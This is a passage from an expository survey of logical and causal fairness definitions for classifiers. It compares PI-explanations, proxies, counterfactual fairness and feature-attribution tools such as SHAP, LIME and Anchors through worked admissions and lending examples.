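| b | c | a | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

No two possible instances have the same values of b and c, so there are no pairs to compare under constrained FTU, and the classifier passes even though its output is the protected feature. It fails the existential fairness test. In the second row, {b, c} guarantees the decision but covers only that row, while {a} also covers the third. {a} therefore strictly subsumes {b, c} and is the only PI-explanation. The same is true in every other row.

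A classifier can fail in this way even if it isn't given the protected feature. In another of their examples, a company lets employees work from home if they have recently taken parental leave, unless they are part-time and took leave both before and after the birth. The rule does not mention sex, so it satisfies constrained FTU. But the company requires women who give birth to take both periods of leave, and it does not let part-time men take both. So every part-time man who has taken leave can work from home, but no part-time woman can. The only PI-explanation for refusing a part-time woman who has taken leave is {female, part-time}.

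The company might object that its rule depends only on leave and working hours. We cannot settle that objection using existential fairness, which concerns which people get which decisions, not which features the program reads. In the example with a, b and c, a program that computed "b exclusive-or c" without reading a would get the same verdict as the original program, because the two make the same decision on every possible instance.

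Cooper and Bousdira also consider treating more features as protected. Under their "fairness through causal independence", a classifier may not depend on any feature that a protected feature influences, directly or indirectly, in a causal diagram. If the diagram shows that sex influences who takes parental leave, the rule on working from home fails this test. The definition can be too strict because some influences may be acceptable. Experts in the field would have to decide which ones.

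A classifier can also be existentially fair without being universally fair. Suppose the adoption agency changes its rule and approves a couple only if the child is of the same race as both parents. Every decision has a PI-explanation without the protected feature. For example, the agency can reject a mixed-race couple because the child is not of the same race as the second parent. But it still rejects every mixed-race couple, so {¬s} is also a PI-explanation for each of those rejections, and the classifier is not universally fair. It would be universally fair if the agency instead required the child to be of the same race as at least one parent.

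All three tests agree if no constraint links protected features to unprotected ones. To prove this, it is enough to show that constrained FTU then implies universal fairness:

1. Take any PI-explanation of the decision on an instance x, and any possible instance y that shares the unprotected values in the explanation.
2. Let z have the unprotected values of y and the protected values of x. It is possible, because each part satisfies its own constraints and no constraint links the two parts.
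3. The decision on z is the same as on y, by constrained FTU. It is also the same as on x, because z has every value in the explanation.
4. The decisions on x and y are therefore the same, so the unprotected values in the explanation were enough. As the explanation is minimal, it contains no protected feature.

In the example with a, b and c, the second step fails because combining the value of a from one row with different values of b and c from another may produce an impossible instance.

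### What each test costs

Constrained FTU is the easiest of the three to check. One call to an ordinary logic solver is enough, as it is without constraints, if formulas can express both the classifier and the constraints.

Checks based on PI-explanations are harder because they require comparing explanations with one another. A solver must find a set of values that guarantees the decision for every possible instance containing them, then check that no other such set strictly subsumes it. Each switch between "there is" and "for every" moves a problem one level up the polynomial hierarchy. The table shows where Cooper and Bousdira place each check in that hierarchy.

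| Test | One decision | Whole classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Existential fairness | Σ₃ᵖ (third level) | Π₄ᵖ (fourth level) |
| Universal fairness | Π₃ᵖ (third level) | Π₃ᵖ (third level) |
| Constrained FTU | – | coNP (first level), and as hard as any problem there |

The entries for existential and universal fairness are upper bounds, and it is an open question whether checking a single decision is that hard. Both tests need a solver for formulas with several layers of "there is" and "for every". Cooper and Bousdira give no running times and accept that the high complexity makes their definitions difficult to apply. *Deriving Provably Correct Explanations for Decision Trees* points out that, even for decision trees, the type of constraint can strongly affect how hard explanations are to find.

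Cooper and Bousdira call the constraints "loose" at an instance if none of its protected values strictly subsumes its unprotected values taken together. This always holds when the unprotected values do not determine any protected feature. At such an instance, a decision that satisfies constrained FTU is also existentially fair, so it is enough to test for constrained FTU, which takes less computation.

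An auditor can check for looseness before seeing the classifier, because it depends only on the constraints. This check is in Π₂ᵖ, so it is harder than constrained FTU but easier than the full test. In the working-from-home example, the constraints are loose for a full-time man who has taken no leave, because a woman could have the same record. They are not loose for a part-time employee who took leave both before and after the birth, because that employee must be a woman. The auditor needs the full test only for instances where the constraints are not loose.

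## Proxies for protected features

The main objection to testing for dependence is that a lender can pass by deleting race from its classifier's inputs. The classifier then satisfies fairness through unawareness (FTU), because changing an applicant's race cannot change the decision. But the applicant's postcode or purchase history may carry the same information, and a classifier trained on past decisions can learn to use it. Gajane and Pechenizkiy therefore doubt that FTU is suitable where easily available features reveal a protected one.

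### Having a proxy and using it

*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) describes four ways a bank could decide on home loans in a city where some postcodes are mostly white and others mostly Black.

| The bank lends to | Reads race? | Outcomes differ by race? | Uses a proxy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| white applicants | yes | yes | no, it uses race itself |
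| applicants from mostly white postcodes | no | yes | yes |
| applicants from two postcodes, one mostly white and one mostly Black | no | no | no |
| applicants from mostly white postcodes, and people with little interest in a loan | no | no | yes |

The bank in the last row disguises its rule by making extra offers to people who will probably decline them. If race is the only protected feature, the basic logical test detects only the bank in the first row. Comparing outcomes detects the first two banks but cannot distinguish the last bank from the innocent one above it. Datta and colleagues therefore search the program itself for an intermediate step that is strongly associated with race and also influences the decision.

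Datta and colleagues first define a perfect proxy for race as a variable that determines race and that race determines in turn. Because of the second condition, the definition does not flag the innocent bank: an applicant's postcode may reveal race, but race does not reveal whether the applicant lives in one of the two approved postcodes. Without this condition, the definition would also flag most machine-learned models, because with enough features the inputs taken together can predict almost any protected feature. Datta and colleagues call perfect proxies too strong a requirement in practice, and look for strong associations instead.

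### Proxies in a context

Sonna and Grastien define proxies using constraints alone. Let K be the constraints and p the protected feature. Another feature q is a proxy for p if there are values ν_q and ν_p, and a condition Φ that mentions neither feature, such that:

- K and Φ alone do not imply p = ν_p;
- K, Φ and q = ν_q together imply p = ν_p;
- some possible instance satisfies K, Φ and q = ν_q.

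The paper calls Φ the context. It prints the middle condition with "does not imply", but its commentary and one of its proofs require "imply". As printed, the definition would make shoe size a proxy for race even if the two were unrelated.

One example is a constraint on the German Credit data that rules out single women who borrow to buy a car. Among applicants borrowing for a car, marital status is therefore a proxy for gender, because anyone single must be a man. Neither being single nor borrowing for a car reveals gender on its own.

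Sonna and Grastien prove that whenever such a proxy exists, two classifiers can make the same decision about every possible person, yet only one of them counts as biased under the usual definition. For example, suppose an unbiased classifier is changed only in its decision about one impossible person, such as a single woman who borrows for a car. The new classifier is biased because it treats her differently from an otherwise identical man, even though its decisions about possible people haven't changed.

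They call an explanation a "factor of proxy discrimination" if it omits the protected feature but every possible instance it covers has the same value of that feature. A decision is biased if each of its explanations either contains the protected feature or is a factor of this kind.

### Yahya's good rating

Yahya is a single man who wants to buy a car, and the neural network that rated Hawa also rates him a good credit risk. The explanation for his rating, {A, ¬S, ¬D, P, M}, consists of his age, his savings, the short duration of his last credit, his plan to buy a car and his being single. It does not include gender, so the decision is unbiased by Darwiche and Hirth's test. But P and M together imply that the applicant is a man. Sonna and Grastien conclude that Yahya got a good rating primarily because of his gender.

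Their own definition supports that conclusion only if every explanation of the decision is biased, and they show this for only one. Yahya has four unprotected values that this explanation does not use. An explanation that used some of them instead of P or M would cover women as well.

Four runs of the network would settle the matter. An explanation that omits gender covers both sexes if it also omits marital status or the purpose of the loan. To find out whether one exists, we can free gender together with each of these features in turn, leaving out the impossible woman. This gives two pairs of altered applicants:

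- a man and a woman who are not single and want a car;
- a single man and a single woman who want to borrow for something else.

If both members of either pair get a good rating, Yahya has an explanation that covers women, and the decision is not biased.

The constraint probably comes from a mistake in the data's documentation. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the dataset, single men share a code with women who are not single, so nobody can recover the applicants' sex. The repository's original table gave single women their own code, but R Documentation's *german {gamclass}* lists only the other four codes as occurring in the data. Anyone who trusted the original table would therefore find no single women for any loan purpose.

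Yahya's case still works as an illustration, but it is not evidence about borrowers. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) reports that many group fairness studies kept extracting sex from this column even after the correction. Ignatiev and colleagues and Calzavara and colleagues used sound methods, but their earlier results about sex in the German data presumably have the same weakness, because the feature they tested is not really sex.

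### Aptitude

Sonna and Grastien call the decision on Yahya biased, but they also call it fair, arguing that the same aptitude can appear differently in different groups. An aptitude is a property that matters for the task and does not depend on group membership, such as being likely to repay a loan. The lender cannot observe this likelihood directly, so it relies on features that may indicate it differently for men and women.

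One way to handle proxies is to assume a mapping that pairs each explanation for one group with a counterpart for the other. The two must agree on the "base" features, which have the same meaning in both groups, but may differ in the protected feature and its proxies. A decision then counts as fair if at least one of its explanations has a counterpart that leads to the same decision.

For Yahya, the base features include age, savings and the duration of the last credit, while marital status and the purpose of the loan may vary. They give the counterpart {A, ¬G, ¬S, ¬D, ¬M}, a woman with the same base values who is not single. The network also classifies her as a good risk, so they consider Yahya fairly treated. They add that bias may sometimes be necessary for fairness, because matching explanations across groups may have to mention gender or a proxy for it.

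If this counterpart is a valid explanation, it also determines the result of one of the four runs. A woman who is not single but otherwise matches Yahya has all five of the counterpart's values, so she gets a good rating. If a man who is not single but otherwise matches Yahya also gets a good rating, the decision was not biased.

The idea of aptitude makes sense where independent evidence supports the mapping. A running club that wants equally talented men and women may reasonably set them different qualifying times. But Sonna and Grastien give no evidence that being a single man who buys a car indicates the same thing as being a woman who is not single, and their definition does not require any.

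Without such evidence, plain discrimination can count as fair under the definition. Suppose a college admits men with a good GPA, but admits women with a good GPA only if they also pass an exam. If we treat the exam as a feature that may differ between groups, {good GPA, male} has the counterpart {good GPA, female, passed exam}. Both lead to admission, so the men's admissions count as fair. Whether the exam corrects for a real difference or just puts an extra burden on women depends on facts outside the definition.

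### When one feature duplicates another

Cooper and Bousdira give an example for which their definition gives a different result from Sonna and Grastien's. There are two yes-or-no features, a and b, and only a is protected. A constraint makes them always equal, so the only possible instances are (0, 0) and (1, 1). The classifier outputs a, and each decision has two explanations, {a} and {b}.

Sonna and Grastien consider {a} biased because it contains the protected feature, and {b} biased because every instance it covers has the same value of a. Since every explanation is biased, they consider the decision biased too. For Cooper and Bousdira, {a} and {b} cover the same instances, so neither strictly subsumes the other and both are PI-explanations. Since {b} contains no protected feature, the decision is existentially but not universally fair.

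Sonna and Grastien ask whether the reasons for a decision could apply to people in both groups. Cooper and Bousdira ask whether an explanation that omits the protected feature can cover as many cases as one that includes it. With a single protected feature, the first standard is at least as strict as the second. If an explanation covers both groups, any explanation that strictly subsumes it also covers both groups, and so cannot contain the protected feature. The widest such explanation is therefore a fair PI-explanation.

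Neither standard depends on what b is. Let a be "is a man", and suppose b is "holds a pilot's licence", at an airline where every licensed applicant happens to be a man. Or suppose b is "applied on a blue form", where the employer gives blue forms only to men. The decisions are the same in both cases, so both employers are biased under Sonna and Grastien's definition and existentially fair under Cooper and Bousdira's. Most people would want to treat them differently, because an airline needs licensed pilots but no employer needs applications on blue forms. To distinguish the two cases, we need to know how b came to match a and whether b is an acceptable ground for the decision.

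### Changing the past as well as the feature

The counterfactual fairness of Kusner and colleagues takes causes into account. Let A be the protected feature, X the other observed features, and U the background facts about a person that nothing else in the model causes. A predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every outcome y and every alternative value a′:

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

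The subscript A←a′ means that we set A to a′ and let the change affect everything that depends on A. Both sides are about the same person, whose actual features are x and a.

We can put numbers on the earlier example in which rich hometowns pay for exam tutoring. Suppose that the college now admits everyone who passes the exam, and that hometown is the only protected feature. Of every 100 applicants from either kind of hometown, 50 would pass with or without tutoring, 30 would pass only with it, and 20 would fail regardless. Lisa comes from a rich hometown and passed. The calculation has three steps:

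1. Infer her background from what we know. She is one of the 80 in 100 who pass with tutoring, and 50 of those 80 would have passed anyway, so the chance that she would have passed without it is 62.5%.
2. Change her hometown to a poorer one, leaving her background alone.
3. Work out the decision. She now gets in with a probability of 62.5%, whereas in fact she was certain to get in.

The two probabilities differ, so the rule is not counterfactually fair, although it never reads the hometown and satisfies FTU.

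Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the protected feature does not influence. Here, the college could admit the people who would pass without tutoring, but it doesn't know who they are. It has to rely on assumptions, which data may not be enough to check. Suppose instead that 40 applicants in 100 would pass either way, 40 only with tutoring, 10 only without it (perhaps because the tutors confuse them), and 10 never. The pass rates are still 80% with tutoring and 50% without, but Lisa's chance of passing without tutoring falls to 50%. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions are generally impossible to falsify, even with experiments on every variable.

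"Counterfactual Fairness" tests the approach on records of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades. One model assumes that race, sex and a hidden variable, knowledge, all affect grades and test scores, and it predicts from the estimated knowledge. Another subtracts the part of each student's GPA and LSAT score that race and sex predict, and uses the remainder. The prediction error was 0.929 for the first and 0.918 for the second, compared with 0.894 for a model that only left out race and sex and 0.873 for one that used everything. The counterfactually fair models were therefore somewhat less accurate, at least as measured against grades that the researchers believe are themselves biased.

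Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that counterfactual fairness achieves little more than equal acceptance rates. The two can coincide, as in the college example. Both kinds of hometown have the same mix of backgrounds, so a rule that depends only on background admits the same share of applicants from each. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects the equivalence.

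### Influences that we accept

Under counterfactual fairness, the exam is tainted because hometown affects the result. The college may reply that it needs students who can pass the exam, however they learned the material. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) accommodates this reply by defining a resolving variable as one that the protected feature influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. A decision shows unresolved discrimination if a causal path leads from the protected feature to the decision without passing through a resolving variable. The college's rule therefore shows unresolved discrimination unless the exam result is a resolving variable.

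Their main example is the University of California, Berkeley, which admitted a smaller share of female applicants than of male applicants. Women had applied to more competitive departments, and after adjusting for department, their acceptance rate was slightly higher than men's. If choice of department is resolving, the overall gap does not count against the university. Someone who thinks women were steered away from some departments may not accept that the choice is resolving.

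Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no criterion based only on the joint statistics of features, decisions and outcomes can determine in general whether unresolved discrimination exists, because two causal diagrams, one with unresolved discrimination and one without, can produce identical data. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, reach a similar conclusion about whether a model's reasoning is fair.

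Cooper and Bousdira's fairness through causal independence is a purely logical version of counterfactual fairness. It needs only a diagram of causes, without probabilities or hidden percentages. In the example, an arrow runs from hometown to exam result, so a rule that depends on the result fails. The rule would still fail if tutoring made a difference to only one applicant in a thousand. Cooper and Bousdira mention resolving variables as a possible exception but do not include them in the definition.

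*On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models* (Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines a system as fair if changing the protected features never changes the decision while certain "allowed" inputs stay fixed. This definition requires identical decisions rather than equal probabilities. In one of the paper's examples, men have high salaries and women low ones, and a bank approves a loan if the amount is low or the salary is high. The bank refuses a woman who asks for a large loan but would approve her if she were a man, because her salary would then be high, so the system is unfair. If salary is allowed, it stays low when her gender changes, so the bank still refuses her and the system is fair.

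Allowing a variable can also make a fair system unfair. Suppose the bank adds a measure of impulsivity, which is low for women and high for men, and approves anyone with a high salary or low impulsivity. It now approves everybody. But if salary is allowed, changing a woman into a man leaves her low salary the same and makes impulsivity high, so the bank refuses. The list of allowed variables therefore needs as much care as the list of protected ones.

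A causal test can also miss a proxy because the protected feature does not cause it. Chockler and Halpern point out that the religion of an applicant's parents is a good guide to the applicant's own, but the applicant's religion does not influence theirs. Kusner and colleagues would handle this case by adding the parents' religion to the protected features. Other cases are harder to spot. For example, a bank could hide applicants' gender in an allowed variable by replacing the last digit of every salary with 0 for men and 1 for women.

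### Equal treatment and unequal rates

As with the rule G ∧ E, a classifier that ignores sex can still select men and women at different rates, and in real data the gap can be large. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) reports that in the Adult data, men who work more than 40 hours a week outnumber such women by about seven to one, while men outnumber women overall by only about two to one. A rule that selects everyone who works more than 40 hours would select men at about three and a half times the rate of women, even though sex never affects its decisions. In another set of US census records, 10.03% of men and 2.51% of women have a high income, so even a perfectly accurate classifier of income would select men at about four times the rate of women.

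The definitions that use constraints do not solve this problem, because a constraint must hold in every case. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from the north of a city, 990 from Black applicants and ten from white applicants. In the south, the numbers are reversed. The lender approves everyone from the south and refuses everyone from the north, so it approves 99% of white applicants and 1% of Black applicants.

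All four combinations of race and district occur, so no constraint connects them. The only explanation of a refusal is {north}, which covers ten white people as well as 990 Black people. District is therefore not a proxy for race under Sonna and Grastien's definition, and the refusals are unbiased. They are also universally fair under Cooper and Bousdira's definition. If the 20 exceptions were impossible, race and district would match perfectly, like a and b. Every decision would then be biased under Sonna and Grastien's definition, even though the lender's rule would be the same and its approval rates would change by only one percentage point.

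When the constraints are learned from data, the verdict depends partly on who is in the sample. A random sample of 50 northern applicants has about a 60% chance of including no white ones, and a program that looks for rules without exceptions would then produce the rule that everyone in the north is Black. That false rule gives a more sensible verdict on this lender, but in other cases a false rule could make a good reason look like a proxy. For example, an explanation with a dozen conditions may match only a handful of people in a dataset, and they may all happen to be men.

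Measuring the strength of the association avoids this sudden switch. Chockler and Halpern propose comparing how likely a protected value is before and after we learn the inputs that are not allowed. Let q be the probability of that value given the allowed inputs alone, and q′ its probability once we know the other inputs too. If σ is the standard deviation of the protected feature and ε is a threshold that a regulator chooses, they require:

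|q′ − q| / σ < ε

Half of the lender's applicants are Black, so the standard deviation of race is 0.5. With no allowed inputs, learning that an applicant lives in the north raises the probability that they are Black from 0.5 to 0.99. Dividing this increase by the standard deviation gives 0.49 / 0.5 = 0.98, which would exceed any reasonable threshold.

The regulator has to check combinations of inputs, because some inputs help predict a protected feature only when combined with others. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, equal shares of men and women own pets, but pet ownership is correlated with salary among men and not among women. Knowing whether someone has a pet then helps in guessing their gender only if we also know their salary. Each combination must also include enough applicants for a meaningful comparison, which limits how many combinations the regulator can check. Chockler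 and Halpern worry that a bank with better machine learning than the regulator could find and use a proxy that the regulator's search had missed.

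## Comparison with feature scores and sampled rules

Most people explain a classifier's decisions with programs such as LIME, SHAP and Anchors, which run the classifier on many altered copies of an instance and summarise the results, but do not prove anything about the classifier. These programs work on almost any model, including ones too large for a solver to analyse, so auditors often use them to look for bias.

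### How the three programs work

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, approximates the classifier near one instance with a weighted sum of features. It generates altered copies of the instance, runs the classifier on them and fits the sum to the results, giving closer copies more influence. The explanation is the list of the sum's coefficients. A negative coefficient for "female" means that, among similar instances, women tended to get lower scores. Users usually ask for a fixed number of features, so sex may be missing from the list even if it has some effect.

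SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, gives every feature a score based on the Shapley value. Lloyd Shapley devised this value in the 1950s to divide the proceeds of a game among cooperating players. SHAP treats the features as the players and divides among them the difference between the model's output for the instance and its average output. A protected feature gets a positive score if it raised the output and a negative score if it lowered it. The exact calculation covers every subset of the features, so the program usually estimates the scores from samples.

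Anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2018, returns a rule such as "if the applicant has a good GPA and is male, admit". It looks for a set of the instance's values such that altered copies keeping those values nearly always get the same decision. The user sets the required frequency, for example 95%. Like an abductive explanation, the rule either includes a protected feature or doesn't, but it is based on a sample of copies and may have exceptions.

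### Bob's scores

Bob has a good GPA (G), did not pass the exam (E), is male (M) and comes from a rich hometown (R). To calculate his exact Shapley values, let φ(S) be the proportion of instances with Bob's values for the features in S that the college admits, counting all sixteen kinds of applicant equally. With n features, the score of feature i is:

Σ over sets S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [φ(S ∪ {i}) − φ(S)]

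The formula has a simple interpretation. Suppose that we reveal Bob's features one at a time in a random order and update his chance of admission after each. A feature's score is the average change in that chance when we reveal it. For Bob's sex, the 24 possible orders give these changes:

| Revealed before his sex | Orders | Chance before | Chance after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 6 | 7/16 | 1/2 | 1/16 |
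| GPA | 2 | 7/8 | 1 | 1/8 |
| exam | 2 | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| GPA and exam | 2 | 3/4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| any set that includes his hometown | 12 | same as after | same as before | 0 |

The average is 11/192, or about 0.057. The same calculation gives the other scores for Bob, and the scores for Lisa and Nancy.

| Applicant | Decision | G | E | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | admit | 0.474 | −0.026 | 0.057 | 0.057 |
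| Lisa | admit | 0.474 | 0.057 | −0.026 | 0.057 |
| Nancy | reject | 0.266 | −0.234 | −0.234 | −0.234 |

Bob's abductive explanations are {G, M} and {G, R}, and his contrastive explanations are {G} and {M, R}. The scores partly agree with these, since his GPA is in both abductive explanations and has by far the highest score. But the scores for M and R don't show that Bob would be rejected if both changed and still admitted if only one did. A rich hometown has a score of 0.057 for both Bob and Lisa, although Bob's admission is biased and Lisa's is not.

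Even a full set of exact scores can leave the question open. Consider two colleges that use the same four features and reject very few people:

- College A rejects applicants who have a good GPA and passed the exam but are female and from a poorer hometown. It also rejects men from rich hometowns who have neither a good GPA nor a pass.
- College B rejects men with a good GPA who did not pass the exam and come from a poorer hometown. It also rejects women from rich hometowns who passed the exam but have a poor GPA.

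Both colleges admit a man with a good GPA, a pass and a rich hometown. By symmetry, his four features have equal scores at each college, and these add up to 1 − 14/16, so every score is 1/32. College A would reject him if his sex and hometown both changed, so his admission there is biased. At College B, no change to those two features would alter the decision, so his admission there is unbiased even though the scores are the same.

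### Irrelevant features with high scores

A feature is relevant to a decision if it occurs in at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. Nancy's GPA is irrelevant to her rejection, because she would have been rejected with any GPA. Yet her GPA has the largest absolute score of her four features.

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, looked for such cases in all 65,534 non-constant Boolean functions of four features. They calculated exact Shapley values and all the explanations for each of the 16 instances of each function, treating all instances as equally likely. The last column of the table shows the number of cases they found divided by the total number of instances.

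| Pattern, ignoring signs | Functions with at least one case | Cases per 100 instances |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% | 74.6 |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% | 10.0 |
| A relevant feature has a score of zero | 11.90% | 4.1 |
| An irrelevant feature has the highest score | 1.90% | 0.16 |

The percentages of functions are higher than the rates per instance because a function is counted if even one of its 16 instances is bad. Most of these functions are also unlike anything a developer would train, and *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) acknowledges the objection that counterexamples should come from practical classifiers. But larger functions can have these problems too, as *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that affected functions exist for any number of features from four upwards.

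A score of zero is the more serious error in a search for bias. A truth table in Marques-Silva's *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) can be read as another admissions rule. Applicants need at least two of three qualifications, A, B and C, and these must include A for men and B for women. The college rejects a woman who has only C. Her scores are −0.125 for lacking A, −0.333 for lacking B, 0.083 for having C and exactly 0 for her sex. The score for sex is 0 because revealing it raises her chance of admission in some orders of revealing the features and lowers it in others, and the changes cancel out. Yet "female and lacks B" is one of her abductive explanations, which proves that the classifier is biased.

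Cancellation can even give a score of 0 to a feature that determines the result on its own. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) describes a model with two yes-or-no features. The model outputs 1 if the first feature is true. Otherwise, it outputs 3/2 if the second feature is true and −1/2 if the second is false. When both are true, the first feature is the only abductive explanation and the only contrastive one, but its score is 0. The irrelevant second feature scores 1/4.

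### What a Shapley value measures

A defender of SHAP could reply that Nancy's scores are not misleading, because her good GPA counted in her favour, as its positive score shows, but the other three features outweighed it. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this kind of argument because an irrelevant feature can neither secure the decision nor change it. They also found functions (11.65% of the total) in which an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one with the same sign.

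Feature scores measure average effects, whereas an explanation of a decision gives the reasons for that one decision. Learning that an applicant has a good GPA raises the chance of admission from 44% to 88%. That is useful to know, but it does not explain why the college rejected Nancy, and anyone who takes the highest score as the main reason for her rejection will be wrong.

Average effects also measure how strongly a feature affects the output, which a yes-or-no test does not. Being female lowered Nancy's score about four times as much as being male raised Bob's. This fits the fact that a change of sex alone would have reversed her decision but not his. When a model outputs a price or a credit score, proof that race has some effect is not enough. An auditor will also want to know the size of the effect, such as whether race changes a price by a cent or by a thousand dollars.

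But the scores depend on how we define the game. If every applicant in the comparison group has a good GPA, revealing Bob's GPA changes nothing and its score is 0, even though he would lose his place without a good GPA. Sex likewise scores 0 if the group contains only men.

When features are correlated, we must also choose whether revealing one feature should change our estimates of the others. In the tutoring example, 80% of applicants from rich hometowns pass the exam and get in, compared with 50% of the others. Suppose half the applicants come from rich hometowns, so 65% pass overall. When we reveal that Lisa comes from a rich hometown, we can raise her estimated chance of passing from 65% to 80%, which gives her hometown a score of 0.075. Or we can keep the estimate at 65%, since the college doesn't use hometowns, which gives a score of 0. The first method picks up some of the influence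 of a proxy, while the second reflects only what the classifier uses.

With the second version, an exact non-zero score for a protected feature proves that the classifier is biased, provided that every combination of features is possible. If the classifier never depended on the feature, revealing it would never change the average output, and every term in the formula would be 0. Lisa's sex has a score of −0.026 because the college's rule depends on sex, although sex is irrelevant to Lisa's own admission. A biased classifier can still give a protected feature a score of 0, as the example of the woman with only qualification C shows. A small non-zero score estimated from a sample may be noise.

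Some researchers compare scores across whole groups instead of interpreting them one person at a time. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, defines equal treatment as the condition that people's feature scores are statistically independent of their protected characteristics. The test uses a second classifier to predict the protected characteristic from the scores, and the original model fails if those predictions are better than chance.

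This test is stricter than demographic parity. Suppose a college admits equal shares of men and women, but the men get in mainly through their GPAs and the women mainly through the exam. The feature scores would reveal this difference even though the acceptance rates are equal. But like demographic parity, the test can flag a classifier that never depends on sex.

### Revised scores

Létoffé and colleagues attribute the errors to the choice of game, not to Shapley values themselves. They keep Shapley's formula but replace the average output φ(S). In their main version, a set of features has value 1 if it is a weak abductive explanation and 0 otherwise. A feature's score is then 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. Using weak contrastive explanations instead gives the same scores.

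Bob's revised scores are 2/3 for GPA, 1/6 each for sex and hometown, and 0 for the exam. Nancy's GPA score falls to 0, and her other three features get 1/3 each under the definition just given, or −1/3 each under the opposite sign convention.

When every combination of features is possible, a decision is universally fair if and only if all its protected features score 0. But these scores cannot show whether a decision is biased. For example, Lisa's hometown scores 1/6, the same as Bob's, and every feature of the man admitted by both College A and College B scores 1/4 at each college.

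A simpler revision replaces the model's output with 1 if the decision matches the original and 0 otherwise. In tests on six small decision trees with more than two classes, SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of 112 instances, and the revised program never did. But this revision makes no real difference to a yes-or-no classifier. It would only reverse the signs of Nancy's scores, so her GPA would still come first.

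It is uncertain how far ordinary SHAP scores differ from logical explanations in practice. In the 2020 experiment with real and fake images of digits, Ignatiev and colleagues collected the pixels in the 100 smallest contrastive explanations for each of 100 images, about 60 pixels per image. They compared these with the same number of top-ranked SHAP pixels. On average, 40% were the same, whereas about 8% would be expected if the pixels were chosen at random from the 784 in an image. They call this a significant correlation, but it measures only the overlap between the two sets, not whether pixels with higher scores occur in more explanations.

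Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, compared SHAP with nuSHAP, a program that estimates the revised scores, on 11 datasets. They used 50 instances from each dataset, or 20 for images of digits, and measured how far the two programs agreed on the five most important features, from 0 (no agreement) to 1. The average was 0.84 for a small dataset about irises, 0.37 for the Adult data and 0.0 for the digits. They summarise the results as "essentially no correlation", which fits the datasets with many features better than the small ones.

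The result for digits is consistent with the 2020 finding, because agreeing on five pixels out of 784 is much harder than agreeing on 24 out of 60. nuSHAP also checked each set of features only against the instances that SHAP had sampled. Its scores were therefore estimates too, so a score of zero does not prove that a feature is irrelevant to the model's decision.

Létoffé and colleagues argue that researchers should reassess the main conclusions of the many publications that rely on SHAP. They quote a defence of SHAP based on its useful discoveries and more than 34,000 citations, and reply that popularity cannot establish rigour. A useful discovery can be good evidence that the scores helped somebody find a real pattern, but it is not evidence that a protected feature with a low score had no effect.

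### Rules with exceptions

Sampled rules are easier to check than scores, because a solver can search for an instance that follows the rule but gets a different decision. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) did this for LIME and Anchors in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*. They trained XGBoost models on five datasets, with 50 trees of depth 3 per class, and explained the decision on every distinct instance. LIME does not produce rules, so they treated its top features as a rule, with the same number of features as an exact explanation of the same decision.

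| Dataset | LIME: no guarantee | Anchors: no guarantee | LIME: minimal guarantee | Anchors: minimal guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 61.3% | 80.5% | 30.8% | 17.9% |
| Lending | 24.0% | 3.0% | 75.6% | 97.0% |
| Recidivism | 94.1% | 99.4% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Compas | 71.9% | 84.4% | 7.5% | 13.9% |
| German | 85.3% | 99.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The remaining explanations guaranteed the decision but included unnecessary features. Rule length helps explain the pattern. For the Lending data, Anchors used 1.3 features on average, and the corrected explanations needed 1.4. For the German data, Anchors used 2.2 on average, but guaranteeing the decision required 9.0.

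An exception to a sampled rule can be an ordinary combination of features. In a dataset about animals, Anchors explained a model's classification of a pit viper as a reptile by its lack of hair, milk, teeth and fins. The toad in that dataset also lacks all four, but the model classified it as an amphibian.

Unlike a true abductive explanation, a rule with exceptions cannot show that a decision is unbiased, because the exceptions may be people of another sex or race. Suppose a lender always refuses members of a minority that makes up one applicant in 25, and accepts everyone else with a steady income. The rule "steady income, so approve" is right 96% of the time but does not include minority membership. Unnecessary features, in contrast, can wrongly suggest bias. If a rule includes sex but would work without it, the inclusion of sex is not evidence that the classifier is biased.

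A fair defence of Anchors is that it is designed to find rules that usually hold, while the solver counts every exception, including combinations of features that no real person could have. When Yu and colleagues excluded combinations that broke rules learned from the data, more of the explanations were correct. The proportion was mostly above 80% for SHAP (treated as a way of selecting features), 60% for Anchors and 40% for LIME. Most of the correct explanations still contained unnecessary features.

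All these figures come from programs used in good faith. People can also manipulate sampled explanations to hide a classifier's reliance on a protected feature, which goes further than a bank choosing which true explanation to disclose.

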